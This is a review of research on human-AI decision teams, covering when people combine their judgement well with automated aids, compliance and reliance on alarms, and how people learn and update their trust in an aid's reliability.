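Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to the ideal. In three experiments with about 110 participants in total, people judged whether random-dot images contained more blue or more orange. The aid had a d′ of 3, which made it right 93 percent of the time. The researchers told participants this figure and gave them feedback after every trial, so ignorance of the aid's reliability is unlikely to explain the results.

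Participants were right about 84 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time with the aid. The aid improved their decisions, but they would have scored 93 percent by simply copying it, and roughly 97 percent by ideally weighting its advice against their own judgment.

Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven models of how two decision-makers might combine their judgements. A positive number in the table means the model predicted a higher d′ than participants achieved.

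| Model | How the team decides | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average the strength of both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the better source | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Average them equally | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Require less evidence for the aid's answer and more against it, by the ideal amount | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "blue" only if both do | +0.46 |
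| Best decides | Always use the answer of the more accurate member | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | When they disagree, follow the aid in a random 93 percent of cases | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | When they disagree, follow the aid in a random half of cases | −0.27 |

Participants' performance came closest to probability matching, one of the two least efficient models. In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number for the strength of its evidence. Participants could have deferred to the aid when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low, but they did no better than participants who saw only the aid's answer, "blue" or "orange". Rewarding correct answers with points made no clear difference either.

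But participants probably weren't choosing at random. Bartlett and McCarley examined how people's answers shifted with the aid's advice, and the pattern matched none of the seven models. Two more flexible accounts fitted about equally well. In one, how often people defer to the aid ranges from almost never to almost always. In the other, which the researchers find more plausible, everyone leans towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should. If so, the shortfall comes from giving a good aid too little weight.

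People may find it harder to combine their judgements with a machine's than with each other's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract on work with a similar aid, reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people and aids did. Sorting dots for 45 minutes is very different from diagnosing a patient, though, so the size of the loss may differ in professional work.

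### Does the team beat its better member?

The broadest evidence on the second test comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

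The human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference in average performance in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. When people chose between fixed options, as they do in most decisions with a recommender, the combinations also did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27).

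The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Both patterns appear in one set of experiments in the data, which used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73 percent) for each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
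|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people had followed the AI in about three quarters of disagreements, chosen at random, we would expect the hotel result. Random following could not produce the bird result, because it would leave the team's accuracy between 73 and 81 percent. Participants in the bird task must have had some ability to tell which of the AI's answers to accept. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust an AI with it. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments did not vary people's skill within the same task.

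The split arises partly because a strong AI leaves little room for improvement. Even an ideal partner who is 77 percent accurate adds only three points to an AI that is 90 percent accurate. But an ideal partner never makes the team worse than the AI alone, so the loss of 0.54 reflects people overruling the AI in the wrong cases.

Even with newer AI, people and AI working together still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. This loss had seemed to be fading in the 2024 analysis, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that its studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then presented a meta-analysis limited to generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers and extract the results. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The combinations again beat people alone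 (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better member (g = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never measured the AI alone, and removing outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, but a serious extraction error is less likely because the results agree with the hand-made analysis of mostly older systems.

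Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten told participants the right answer after each case. The estimated effect of teaming, relative to the better of the human or the AI alone, was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. With both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the estimate rose to 0.30, based on only 24 effect sizes. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Bartlett and McCarley's participants got feedback on every trial and still did worse than their aid, which suggests that feedback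 alone is not enough.

The most striking exception to the 70 percent threshold comes from a study in which people chatted with the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. People were right 55.5 percent of the time alone. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 71 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right 39 percent of the time. After accounting for differences in difficulty and ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and that Llama raised it by 16, even though Llama was less accurate than the people using it.

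People can get more from a chatbot than from a recommender that only states an answer, because they can question the chatbot's reasoning or take a useful fact from a response that reaches the wrong conclusion. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to 1,621 people in an earlier experiment who received one-way advice with explanations. These teams did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. They achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement they could have gained by always choosing correctly between the person's answer and the AI's.

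### What can a person add to a far more accurate recommender?

A person who reviews the same evidence again adds very little. If a recommender gives only a yes or a no and is right 99 percent of the time, the odds in its favour are 99 to 1. A person should therefore overrule it only on evidence at least 99 times as likely if it is wrong as if it is right. Someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5 would have evidence that strong in about 1 percent of the recommender's errors. If the recommender were right 90 percent of the time, the same person could justifiably overrule about 24 percent of its errors, but would also wrongly overrule just over 1 percent of its correct answers.

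A person can contribute much more by having information the recommender lacks. A doctor may know that a patient stopped taking a drug last week, or that a scan belongs to somebody else. One such fact can outweigh odds of 99 to 1 that the system is right, even if the doctor is much less accurate than the system on ordinary cases. The Mars commanders who saw the weather had a small advantage of this sort.

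People can also improve decisions when their mistakes differ from the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because doctors and models made systematically different errors. The researchers pooled the diagnoses statistically, so no doctor had to decide when to overrule a machine. Berger and colleagues note that gains from combining independent human and AI judgements in this way are well documented. A hospital could therefore collect the doctor's opinion before showing the recommendation and combine the two with a formula, although the doctor would no longer make the final decision.

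If the person keeps the final decision, it helps to know which recommendations are doubtful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was more informative, participants were more likely to beat both their own initial accuracy and the AI's. In the dot experiments, however, people ignored the strength ratings, so informative confidence evidently doesn't help in every setting. Another option is to give people and AI separate parts of a task. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results on both comparisons when the work was divided, although the studies that divided it may have differed in other ways too.

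Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm errors cause. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) point out that in radiology or bail decisions, it may be worth keeping a less accurate person who prevents rare but very harmful mistakes. Suppose a recommender makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. Ninety-five of them cause 1 unit of harm each and five cause 1,000 each, for a total of 5,095. A reviewer catches two of the five serious errors but also overturns 50 correct recommendations, each causing 1 unit of harm. Accuracy falls from 99.0 to 98.5 percent, but total harm falls to 3,145. The reviewer is worth having only if they can find those two cases among thousands of routine ones, and people often struggle to catch errors this rare.

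## Do people follow a recommender more as it becomes more reliable?

A more reliable recommender improves decisions only if people take its good advice. People generally follow a recommender more when it is right more often. But they respond mainly to how often a particular kind of advice is right, such as an alarm or a "no alarm" judgement, and this can differ a lot from the recommender's overall reliability.

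### Why one reliability figure is not enough

A hypothetical alarm system monitors 1,000 cases, 50 of which (5 percent) are real hazards. It flags 90 percent of the hazards and 10 percent of the harmless cases.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 99.4% |

The system is correct in 900 of 1,000 cases, so its overall reliability is 90 percent. But only 45 of its 140 alarms are correct, so its positive predictive value is 32 percent. Of its 860 "no alarm" judgements, 855 are correct, so its negative predictive value is over 99 percent. Someone who knew only the 90 percent figure would trust the alarms far too much.

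Both values change with the base rate of hazards (b). If h is the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

**positive predictive value = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)**

**negative predictive value = (1 − b) × (1 − f) / ((1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − h))**

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human factors researcher Joachim Meyer named the two ways of following such a system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance, in this narrow sense, means not acting when it raises none. A rational person would base compliance on the positive predictive value and reliance on the negative predictive value. In the example, that person would leave alone almost all cases without an alarm but consider carefully before acting on an alarm.

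How often alarms must be true to justify acting on them depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless response. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, calculates this threshold for someone who cannot check whether an alarm is true. If the two errors are equally bad, the person should act on alarms only when more than half are true. If a miss is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. By the same reasoning, dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial, where 17.8 percent of alarms were true, should have acted on every alarm if they had no other information and a missed cardiac arrest was at least 4.6 times as bad as a needless response.

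### How following changes with reliability

Schuler also combined the results of 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, one of them with an imperfect aid that gave yes-or-no judgements. Several recorded whether people looked at the underlying evidence before responding (cross-checking) or followed the aid without looking ("blind" compliance or reliance).

| Behaviour | Predictor | Slope | Articles |
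|---|---|---|---|
| Blind compliance with alarms | Positive predictive value | +0.74 | 12 |
| Cross-checking of alarms | Positive predictive value | −0.52 | 3 |
| Blind reliance on silence | Negative predictive value | +0.89 | 9 |
| Cross-checking of silence | Negative predictive value | −0.90 | 2 |

The first slope means that blind compliance is about 7.4 points higher when the share of true alarms is 10 percentage points higher. The slopes for blind compliance and blind reliance do not differ significantly (p = 0.37). Cross-checking seemed to fall faster for silence than for alarms, but that difference was also not significant (p = 0.08), and the cross-checking figures come from very few articles.

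The fitted lines show that people follow blindly more often than they check once the predictive value exceeds about 70 percent for alarms and 60 percent for silence. Schuler notes that Wickens and Dixon also found that aids start to help at 70 percent reliability, and concludes that people check when they should. This argument is weak because Wickens and Dixon's threshold refers to overall reliability and doesn't account for the time and effort a check takes.

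Schuler's own model shows why the cost matters. Let C be the cost of a check, H the difference in value between catching a hazard and missing it, and N the difference between leaving a harmless case alone and acting on it needlessly. If a check always reveals the truth, it is worthwhile only when:

**C / H < positive predictive value < 1 − C / N**

If H and N are equal and the loss from checking is a quarter of either, people should check alarms when between 25 and 75 percent are true, ignore all alarms when fewer are true, and obey all alarms when more are true. If the loss from checking is more than half of either, they should never check.

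Schuler then ran an experiment in which 125 students tracked a moving circle with a joystick while an aid warned them of people hidden in drone images. They had to leave the tracking display to check a warning. A correct answer about the images earned up to 5 points, and participants earned about 4 fewer tracking points on trials where they checked. Given these figures, the best strategy under the model is never to check. In the last quarter of the experiment, participants still checked between 40 and 65 percent of warnings, depending on their group. Their checking may have been less wasteful than it appears, because Schuler estimated the lost tracking points by comparing trials where people chose to check with trials where they didn't. If the worse trackers checked more often, the estimate is too high.

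The same experiment suggests that overall reliability is a poor guide to compliance. The five groups had aids with similar overall reliability, between 62 and 70 percent, but the share of alarms that were true ranged from 18 to 67 percent. By the last quarter, blind compliance ranged from 6 percent in the group with the lowest share of true alarms to 54 percent in the group with the highest.

### Probability matching and all-or-nothing responses

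A gradual rise in average compliance suggests that people match their behaviour to the odds, following an adviser that is right 80 percent of the time in about 80 percent of cases. Bartlett and McCarley tested a version of this strategy, which is called probability matching. It is a poor strategy for someone who has no other information about which advice is right. The random accepter in the earlier calibration example used it and got 68 percent of decisions right instead of 80, a loss of 12 percentage points. In a choice between two options, the loss compared with always following an adviser of reliability r, where r is above one half, is (2r − 1) × (1 − r). It peaks at 12.5 percentage points when r is 75 percent and shrinks to 4.5 points at 95 percent.

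*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested whether individuals behave this way. Students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. An alarm system showed a red light for a faulty container and a green light for a good one. In every condition, the system caught 80 percent of faults and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good containers. The researchers varied only how common faults were, which produced five very different sets of predictive values. The last column is calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

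| Alarms that were true | "No alarm" judgements that were right | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 61% |
| 30% | 93% | 64% |
| 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 70% | 72% | 71% |
| 90% | 41% | 76% |

In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check the alarms, but they knew how good the system was because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and then seen its true figures. When half the alarms or fewer were true, average compliance looked much like probability matching. For example, in the group where 10 percent of alarms were true, people acted on about 16 percent.

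A smooth average can come from a changing mix of people who follow nearly every alarm and people who follow almost none. In the second half of the experiment, 35 of the 56 participants treated at least 90 percent of alarms the same way, either acting on them or ignoring them. When 70 or 90 percent of alarms were true, 16 of 21 people obeyed nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 ignored nearly all, another 16 responded to some, and three obeyed nearly all. Even those who responded to some usually acted on more alarms than matching would predict. For example, they acted on 66 percent when half were true.

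Ignoring alarms after too many false ones is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Manzey and colleagues point out that this was rational in their experiment when fewer than half the alarms were true, because participants couldn't check them and lost as many points for responding to a false alarm as for missing a fault. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic. In a real plant, where a missed fault may do far more harm than a needless inspection, the same behaviour could be disastrous.

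### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed the container's true state. Checking took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. This time, nobody in the groups where only 10 or 30 percent of alarms were true ignored nearly all of them. Checking was the most common response in every group except the one with 90 percent true alarms, where people most often obeyed the alarm without checking.

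Many participants accepted a 10 percent risk of acting needlessly, but hardly any accepted the same risk of missing a fault, although the penalties were equal. The researchers had instead expected people to check most when half the alarms were true and least at the extremes, because an alarm that is wrong 90 percent of the time leaves as little doubt as one that is right 90 percent of the time.

All this checking made people more accurate when the alarms were less reliable. They made the right decision on 98 percent of alarms when only 10 percent were true, compared with 87 percent when 90 percent were true. But checking also reduced their output on the other task. In the three groups with the least trustworthy alarms, participants completed about 61 arithmetic orders on average, down from about 75 in the first experiment.

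The habit largely persisted when Manzey and colleagues lengthened a check to about 14 seconds in a third experiment. When they added another task in a fourth, people began to ignore alarms again. Schuler's participants also ignored many alarms they could have checked. In the group where 18 percent of alarms were true, participants dismissed 36 percent of all alarms without looking by the last quarter. Access to the evidence apparently helps most when people have time to use it.

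### Do false alarms damage only compliance?

Meyer's account implies that people judge alarms and silence separately. If so, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Researchers have disputed this prediction for two decades. It matters to designers because they can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how much evidence triggers an alarm.

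In an early test published in 2006, Dixon and Wickens had participants fly simulated drones while an aid monitored their gauges for failures. The aid either gave extra false alarms or missed extra failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two behaviours were relatively independent. There were signs in their data that false alarms harmed both, but the measures were too insensitive to settle the matter.

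Dixon, Wickens and McCarley used a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007. Thirty-two students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 60 percent of trials. Over 80 trials, one of these imperfect aids gave 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, and never missed a failure. The other gave 8 true alarms, missed 32 failures and never gave a false alarm. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

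The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet during these silent periods they tracked the target worse than people with a perfect aid or no aid. False alarms had apparently reduced their reliance as well as their compliance, whereas misses seemed to affect only reliance. People with the aid that missed failures responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). People with the aid prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm.

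Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms may be distracting, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. The aid prone to false alarms went off in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. The researchers therefore also raise the possibility that participants looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alarm they would soon have to check, while still trusting that silence meant no problem. That would be consistent with much of Meyer's account. The researchers object that these participants responded more slowly, but a check can be slow even when people have prepared for it. The study was also small, with seven or eight people per group in the analysis.

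Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms damaged reliance. In three groups in their first experiment, "no alarm" was right at least 86 percent of the time. Every participant in those groups left nearly all silent cases alone, although between 50 and 90 percent of the alarms were false. But the groups with the most false alarms were also those where "no alarm" was most often right, which could have hidden any harm. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to detect such effects. Schuler's meta-analysis cannot settle the question either, because it relates compliance only to positive predictive value and reliance only to negative predictive value.

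Meyer returned to the question with Wiczorek and Günzler in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, which tested how independent reliance and compliance are. Manzey and colleagues list it among the studies in which false alarms affected both. The evidence suggests that people distinguish between alarms and silence, but that false alarms sometimes make them monitor a silent system more closely than they need to.

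False alarms are not always the worse error. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, for example, pilots did better when most of the alert's errors were false alarms. People also seem to react strongly to small numbers of misses. Schuler cites a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which blind compliance fell by roughly a quarter when the share of true alarms dropped from 90 to 70 percent. Blind reliance fell by as much when the share of correct "no alarm" judgements dropped only from 98 to 93 percent.

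### Advice to act and advice to hold back

The distinction between compliance and reliance also applies to AI systems that recommend a choice. In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022), people decided whether to bet on their team to win in a series of basketball games. Some received recommendations from a highly reliable AI, some from a less reliable one, and a control group received none. Pay depended on performance, and the rewards encouraged risk-taking. Compliance meant betting when the AI advised a bet, and reliance meant passing when it advised a pass.

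The more reliable AI improved accuracy and increased reliance, but it did not increase compliance. It helped mainly by advising people when not to bet. Perhaps people who already wanted to bet needed little persuading, so advice not to bet could change more decisions. If so, a better recommender may have the most effect when it advises against what people are inclined to do. For example, if doctors already tend to order a test, a hospital system might change more decisions by recommending against the test than by recommending it.

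Participants also gave the advice too little weight overall. Their behaviour fitted probability matching only for compliance with the less reliable AI. So although participants responded to reliability, a single curve relating it to how often they followed the advice would have described their behaviour badly.

### When the advice is almost always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people often accept advice from a recommender that is nearly always wrong when they have no way of knowing how bad it is. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language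 model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would answer wrongly almost every time.

In one experiment, people declined to answer 44 percent of the questions without AI, but only 3 percent when they could ask it. In the other four, people declined 17 to 36 percent without AI and again declined fewer with it. Across the conditions without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5 percent without AI to 9.2 percent with it. Since people with AI attempted more questions and still got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given. The researchers measured confidence in one experiment, where it rose with AI from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

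Small financial stakes helped a little. In three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so guessing paid only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In two of the experiments, people chose whether to consult the AI. Those with money at stake consulted it less often, on about 4.9 of six questions in one experiment and 4.5 in the other, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for those without. In the third experiment, the advice appeared automatically. With money at stake, accuracy rose from 7 to 14 percent, and people declined to answer 7 percent of questions instead of 1 percent. People without AI still did much better, with 27 percent correct and 39 percent declined.

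Trusting the AI may have been reasonable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this deference can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know that the experimenters had arranged for it to be wrong so often, and many people have found chatbots good at questions about films. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. The drop in accuracy is real, but it is weak evidence that people follow advice they know to be bad. The students in the chemical plant knew when most alarms were false, and in that case they usually checked the alarms or ignored them.

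The experiments also never varied the AI's reliability, so they cannot show how much less people would have followed a worse adviser, or whether a good one would have reduced "I don't know" answers by as much.

Other research finds that people give advice too little weight. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study in which people took too little account of how good their advisers were. They favoured their own judgement and had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser to the case in front of them. The difference may be partly that people discount advice when they already have an opinion, and few would have one on a question like the colour of a cartoon turtle. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the film questions people also gave up answers they could have got right. They received no feedback during the task that might have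 taught them to be more careful.

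## How do people learn how reliable a recommender is?

When people find out whether a recommender's advice was right, they usually adjust their estimates of its reliability in the right direction. But their estimates lag behind real changes in reliability and shift sharply with the latest success or failure.

### Learning one case at a time

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compares several accounts of this learning. It reanalyses data from 240 students in three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. The students classified ships on a map with an automated aid. Each case had four steps.

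1. The student chose one of six ship types, using a set of rules, and rated their confidence.
2. The aid recommended a classification, which the student accepted or rejected.
3. The student saw the correct answer, and so learned whether the aid had been right.
4. The student moved a slider to show how likely the aid's next classification was to be correct.

Each student did this 120 or 160 times. For most of them, the aid's reliability changed without warning. In the first experiment, it was 90 percent for some students and 60 percent for others, then 75 percent for everyone after 40 cases. In the second, it switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 cases, except in a comparison group, where it stayed at 75 percent. In the third, it started at 90 percent, fell to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 cases, and then returned to 90.

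On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true figure but did not reach it. They also depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right.

### Competing models of learning

A simple Bayesian learner starts with a belief worth a certain number of past cases and adds each new case to the count.

**estimate = (prior successes + observed successes) / (prior cases + observed cases)**

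Suppose someone's initial belief about a recommender is equivalent to having seen 8 successes and 2 failures, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.80. If the recommender then gets 6 of 10 cases right, the estimate falls to 14 out of 20, or 0.70. With a firmer initial belief, equivalent to 80 successes and 20 failures, the same ten cases would lower the estimate only to 0.78.

This learner assumes that reliability never changes, so old cases count as much as new ones. This makes efficient use of the data when reliability is constant, but if reliability drops, the learner can keep trusting the recommender too much. After 90 successes and 10 failures, five errors in the next ten cases would lower the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.86, even if the true reliability had fallen to 0.50.

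The delta rule, a standard model in psychology, gives more weight to recent cases. After each case, the estimate moves part of the way towards what just happened:

**new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)**

The outcome is 1 if the recommender was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.10 and a starting estimate of 0.80, six successes followed by four failures give an estimate of 0.59. If the four failures come first, the estimate is 0.75. The Bayesian learner would reach 0.70 in either order.

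The delta rule can also explain the common finding that one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it. If the estimate is 0.90 and α is 0.10, a failure lowers it by 0.09 and a success raises it by 0.01. The failure changes the estimate more because failures of a good recommender are more surprising. This explanation doesn't assume that people are especially intolerant of machine errors.

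The model that fitted the students best, called a two-kernel delta rule, runs a slow and a fast delta rule side by side. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold. A gap that large suggests that the recommender has changed. The table below uses the average settings from one condition (a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.30) and starts both estimates at 0.80.

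| Recommender's latest answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Wrong | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Right | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The recommender's first error barely changes people's reported estimate of its reliability, but a second error in a row more than halves it. A single success then brings the estimate almost back to its earlier level.

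Strickland and colleagues also tested other models. In some, people judge the recommender from one remembered case or from past sequences that resemble the latest one. In another, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then switch to a new one. The two-speed model fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, and the result in the eighth depended on one unusual student. A single delta rule fitted fairly well, but no one learning rate could reproduce both people's sharp reactions to the latest case and the slower change in their estimates.

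However, individual students varied a great deal. The best-fitting model was clear for 83 percent of them. Among these students, one of the two delta rules fit best for 26 to 61 percent, depending on the condition, and the static Bayesian model fit best for at most 9 percent. Between 7 and 47 percent appeared not to learn at all. This share was highest when reliability dipped only briefly to 70 percent, so some of those students may have seen little reason to change their minds.

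The students' strong reactions to the latest case didn't help them predict the next one. The researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each block of cases, so a success made another success slightly less likely. Outside the laboratory, quick reactions can be useful. If an attacker corrupts a recommender that has worked well for months, a person who weighs every past case equally will be slow to notice.

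### Learning which cases go wrong

The ship aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so the students could learn how reliable it was overall but not which recommendations to doubt.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that could learn a recommender's reliability from experience. The model stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. To predict the outcome of a new case, it blends the outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to those that are recent, frequent or similar to the new one. It can therefore predict that a recommender will do well in one situation and badly in another. The researchers fitted the model to a search task in which people chose between an instant aid that was right 70 percent of the time and a human helper who was always right but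 took five seconds. After a series of these choices, the model's overall estimate of the aid's reliability was close to people's ratings.

People seem able to learn simple differences of this kind. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, 24 participants observed a model that was right 60 or 90 percent of the time, and in some blocks it did better on one letter than on another. They trusted the 90 percent model more overall, and they gave the 60 percent model's answers higher trust ratings on the letter it handled better. Two letters are much easier to distinguish than the many features of a patient or a job applicant.

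### What a short record can reveal

Even an ideal learner can't infer much about a recommender's reliability from a few cases. A recommender that is right 90 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of making no errors in 10 cases (0.9^10). Suppose someone starts out thinking that a recommender is equally likely to be perfect or 90 percent reliable. After ten successes, they should still think there is a 26 percent chance that it is 90 percent reliable. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, they would need 29 cases if the recommender is 90 percent reliable and 299 if it is 99 percent reliable.

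Poor recommenders can also look reliable over a few cases. One that is right 60 percent of the time has about a 17 percent chance of getting at least eight of ten cases right. People often don't wait for a longer record. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), participants watched a simulated robot in virtual reality and judged its reliability before they had enough evidence.

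In many jobs, feedback is also incomplete. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on a recommender's advice will rarely learn whether that person would have done well, so the recruiter can rarely count mistaken rejections when judging the recommender's reliability.

Without any feedback, a person can still notice how often the recommender agrees with them. For a choice between two options, if the person is right with probability h, the recommender with probability r, and their errors are independent:

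**agreement = h × r + (1 − h) × (1 − r)**

How often a recommender agrees with a person is a weak clue to its reliability unless the person is good at the task. Someone who is right 65 percent of the time will agree with a coin toss 50 percent of the time and with a perfect recommender 65 percent of the time. If the recommender's accuracy improves by 10 percentage points, they will see only 1.5 more agreements in 50 cases, which they could hardly notice. An expert who is right 95 percent of the time would see 4.5 more.

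### When reliability changes during use

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that most early research measured trust once, at the end of an experiment. An influential exception is a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which people could run a simulated pasteurisation plant by hand or automatically. Their trust grew as they gained experience, fell when a fault occurred and recovered soon afterwards.

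Recovery may be harder when a system starts out badly. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge whether 300 images contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. For one group, the aid's reliability rose by 10 percentage points every 50 images, from 50 to 100 percent. For another, it fell from 100 to 50 percent. Participants rated their trust every ten images and got no feedback on their answers.

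When the aid got worse, trust started high and declined after a delay. When the aid got better, trust also declined, and kept falling even after the aid became perfect. The researchers' laboratory, the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, offers an explanation in *most people dont trust automation*: people who meet a poor aid may decide early that it isn't worth considering, and then fail to notice that it has improved. They can't have ignored it entirely, though, because their accuracy rose as the aid improved.

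In a second experiment, the aid started at 70 percent reliability, and trust rose as the aid improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the researchers recruited the 70 percent group separately instead of assigning people at random. That group also reported less trust during its first 50 images than the 50 percent group had, even though its aid was better, so the difference between the groups wasn't simply that a better start produced more trust at once.

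Two follow-up experiments used a similar colour task and the same steps in reliability, and each analysed data from 80 participants. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) asked people for an answer before they saw the advice, which made it possible to count how often they changed their answers. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) showed people the correct answer after every image.

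| Experiment | Feedback | Trust as reliability rose from 50% to 100% | Trust as reliability fell from 100% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | None | Fell | Fell after a delay |
| Holland and colleagues | None | No significant change | No significant change |
| Holland and Neyedli | After every image | No significant change, lower throughout | No significant change, higher throughout |

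In the 2024 follow-up, participants' behaviour changed with the aid's reliability, but their trust did not. When they disagreed with the aid, their rate of switching to its answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block as the aid improved and fell by about 3 as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone (p = 0.15 and p = 0.05), but the difference between the two groups' trends was (p < 0.001). These changes are much smaller than the 7 to 9 points in Schuler's analysis of alarms.

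Holland and colleagues take this as evidence that following can change independently of trust. Another explanation is that the disagreements changed. A person whose first answers are right 65 percent of the time is wrong in 35 percent of disagreements with an aid that is no better than a coin toss, and in all disagreements with a perfect aid. People are often less sure of their wrong answers, so they might switch more often with a better aid without noticing that it is better. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare disagreements in which people were equally confident in their first answers.

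Final accuracy is even weaker evidence of learning. If the same person learns nothing about the aid and switches to the aid's answer in a random half of disagreements, their accuracy will still rise from about 58 to 83 percent as the aid's reliability rises from 50 to 100 percent.

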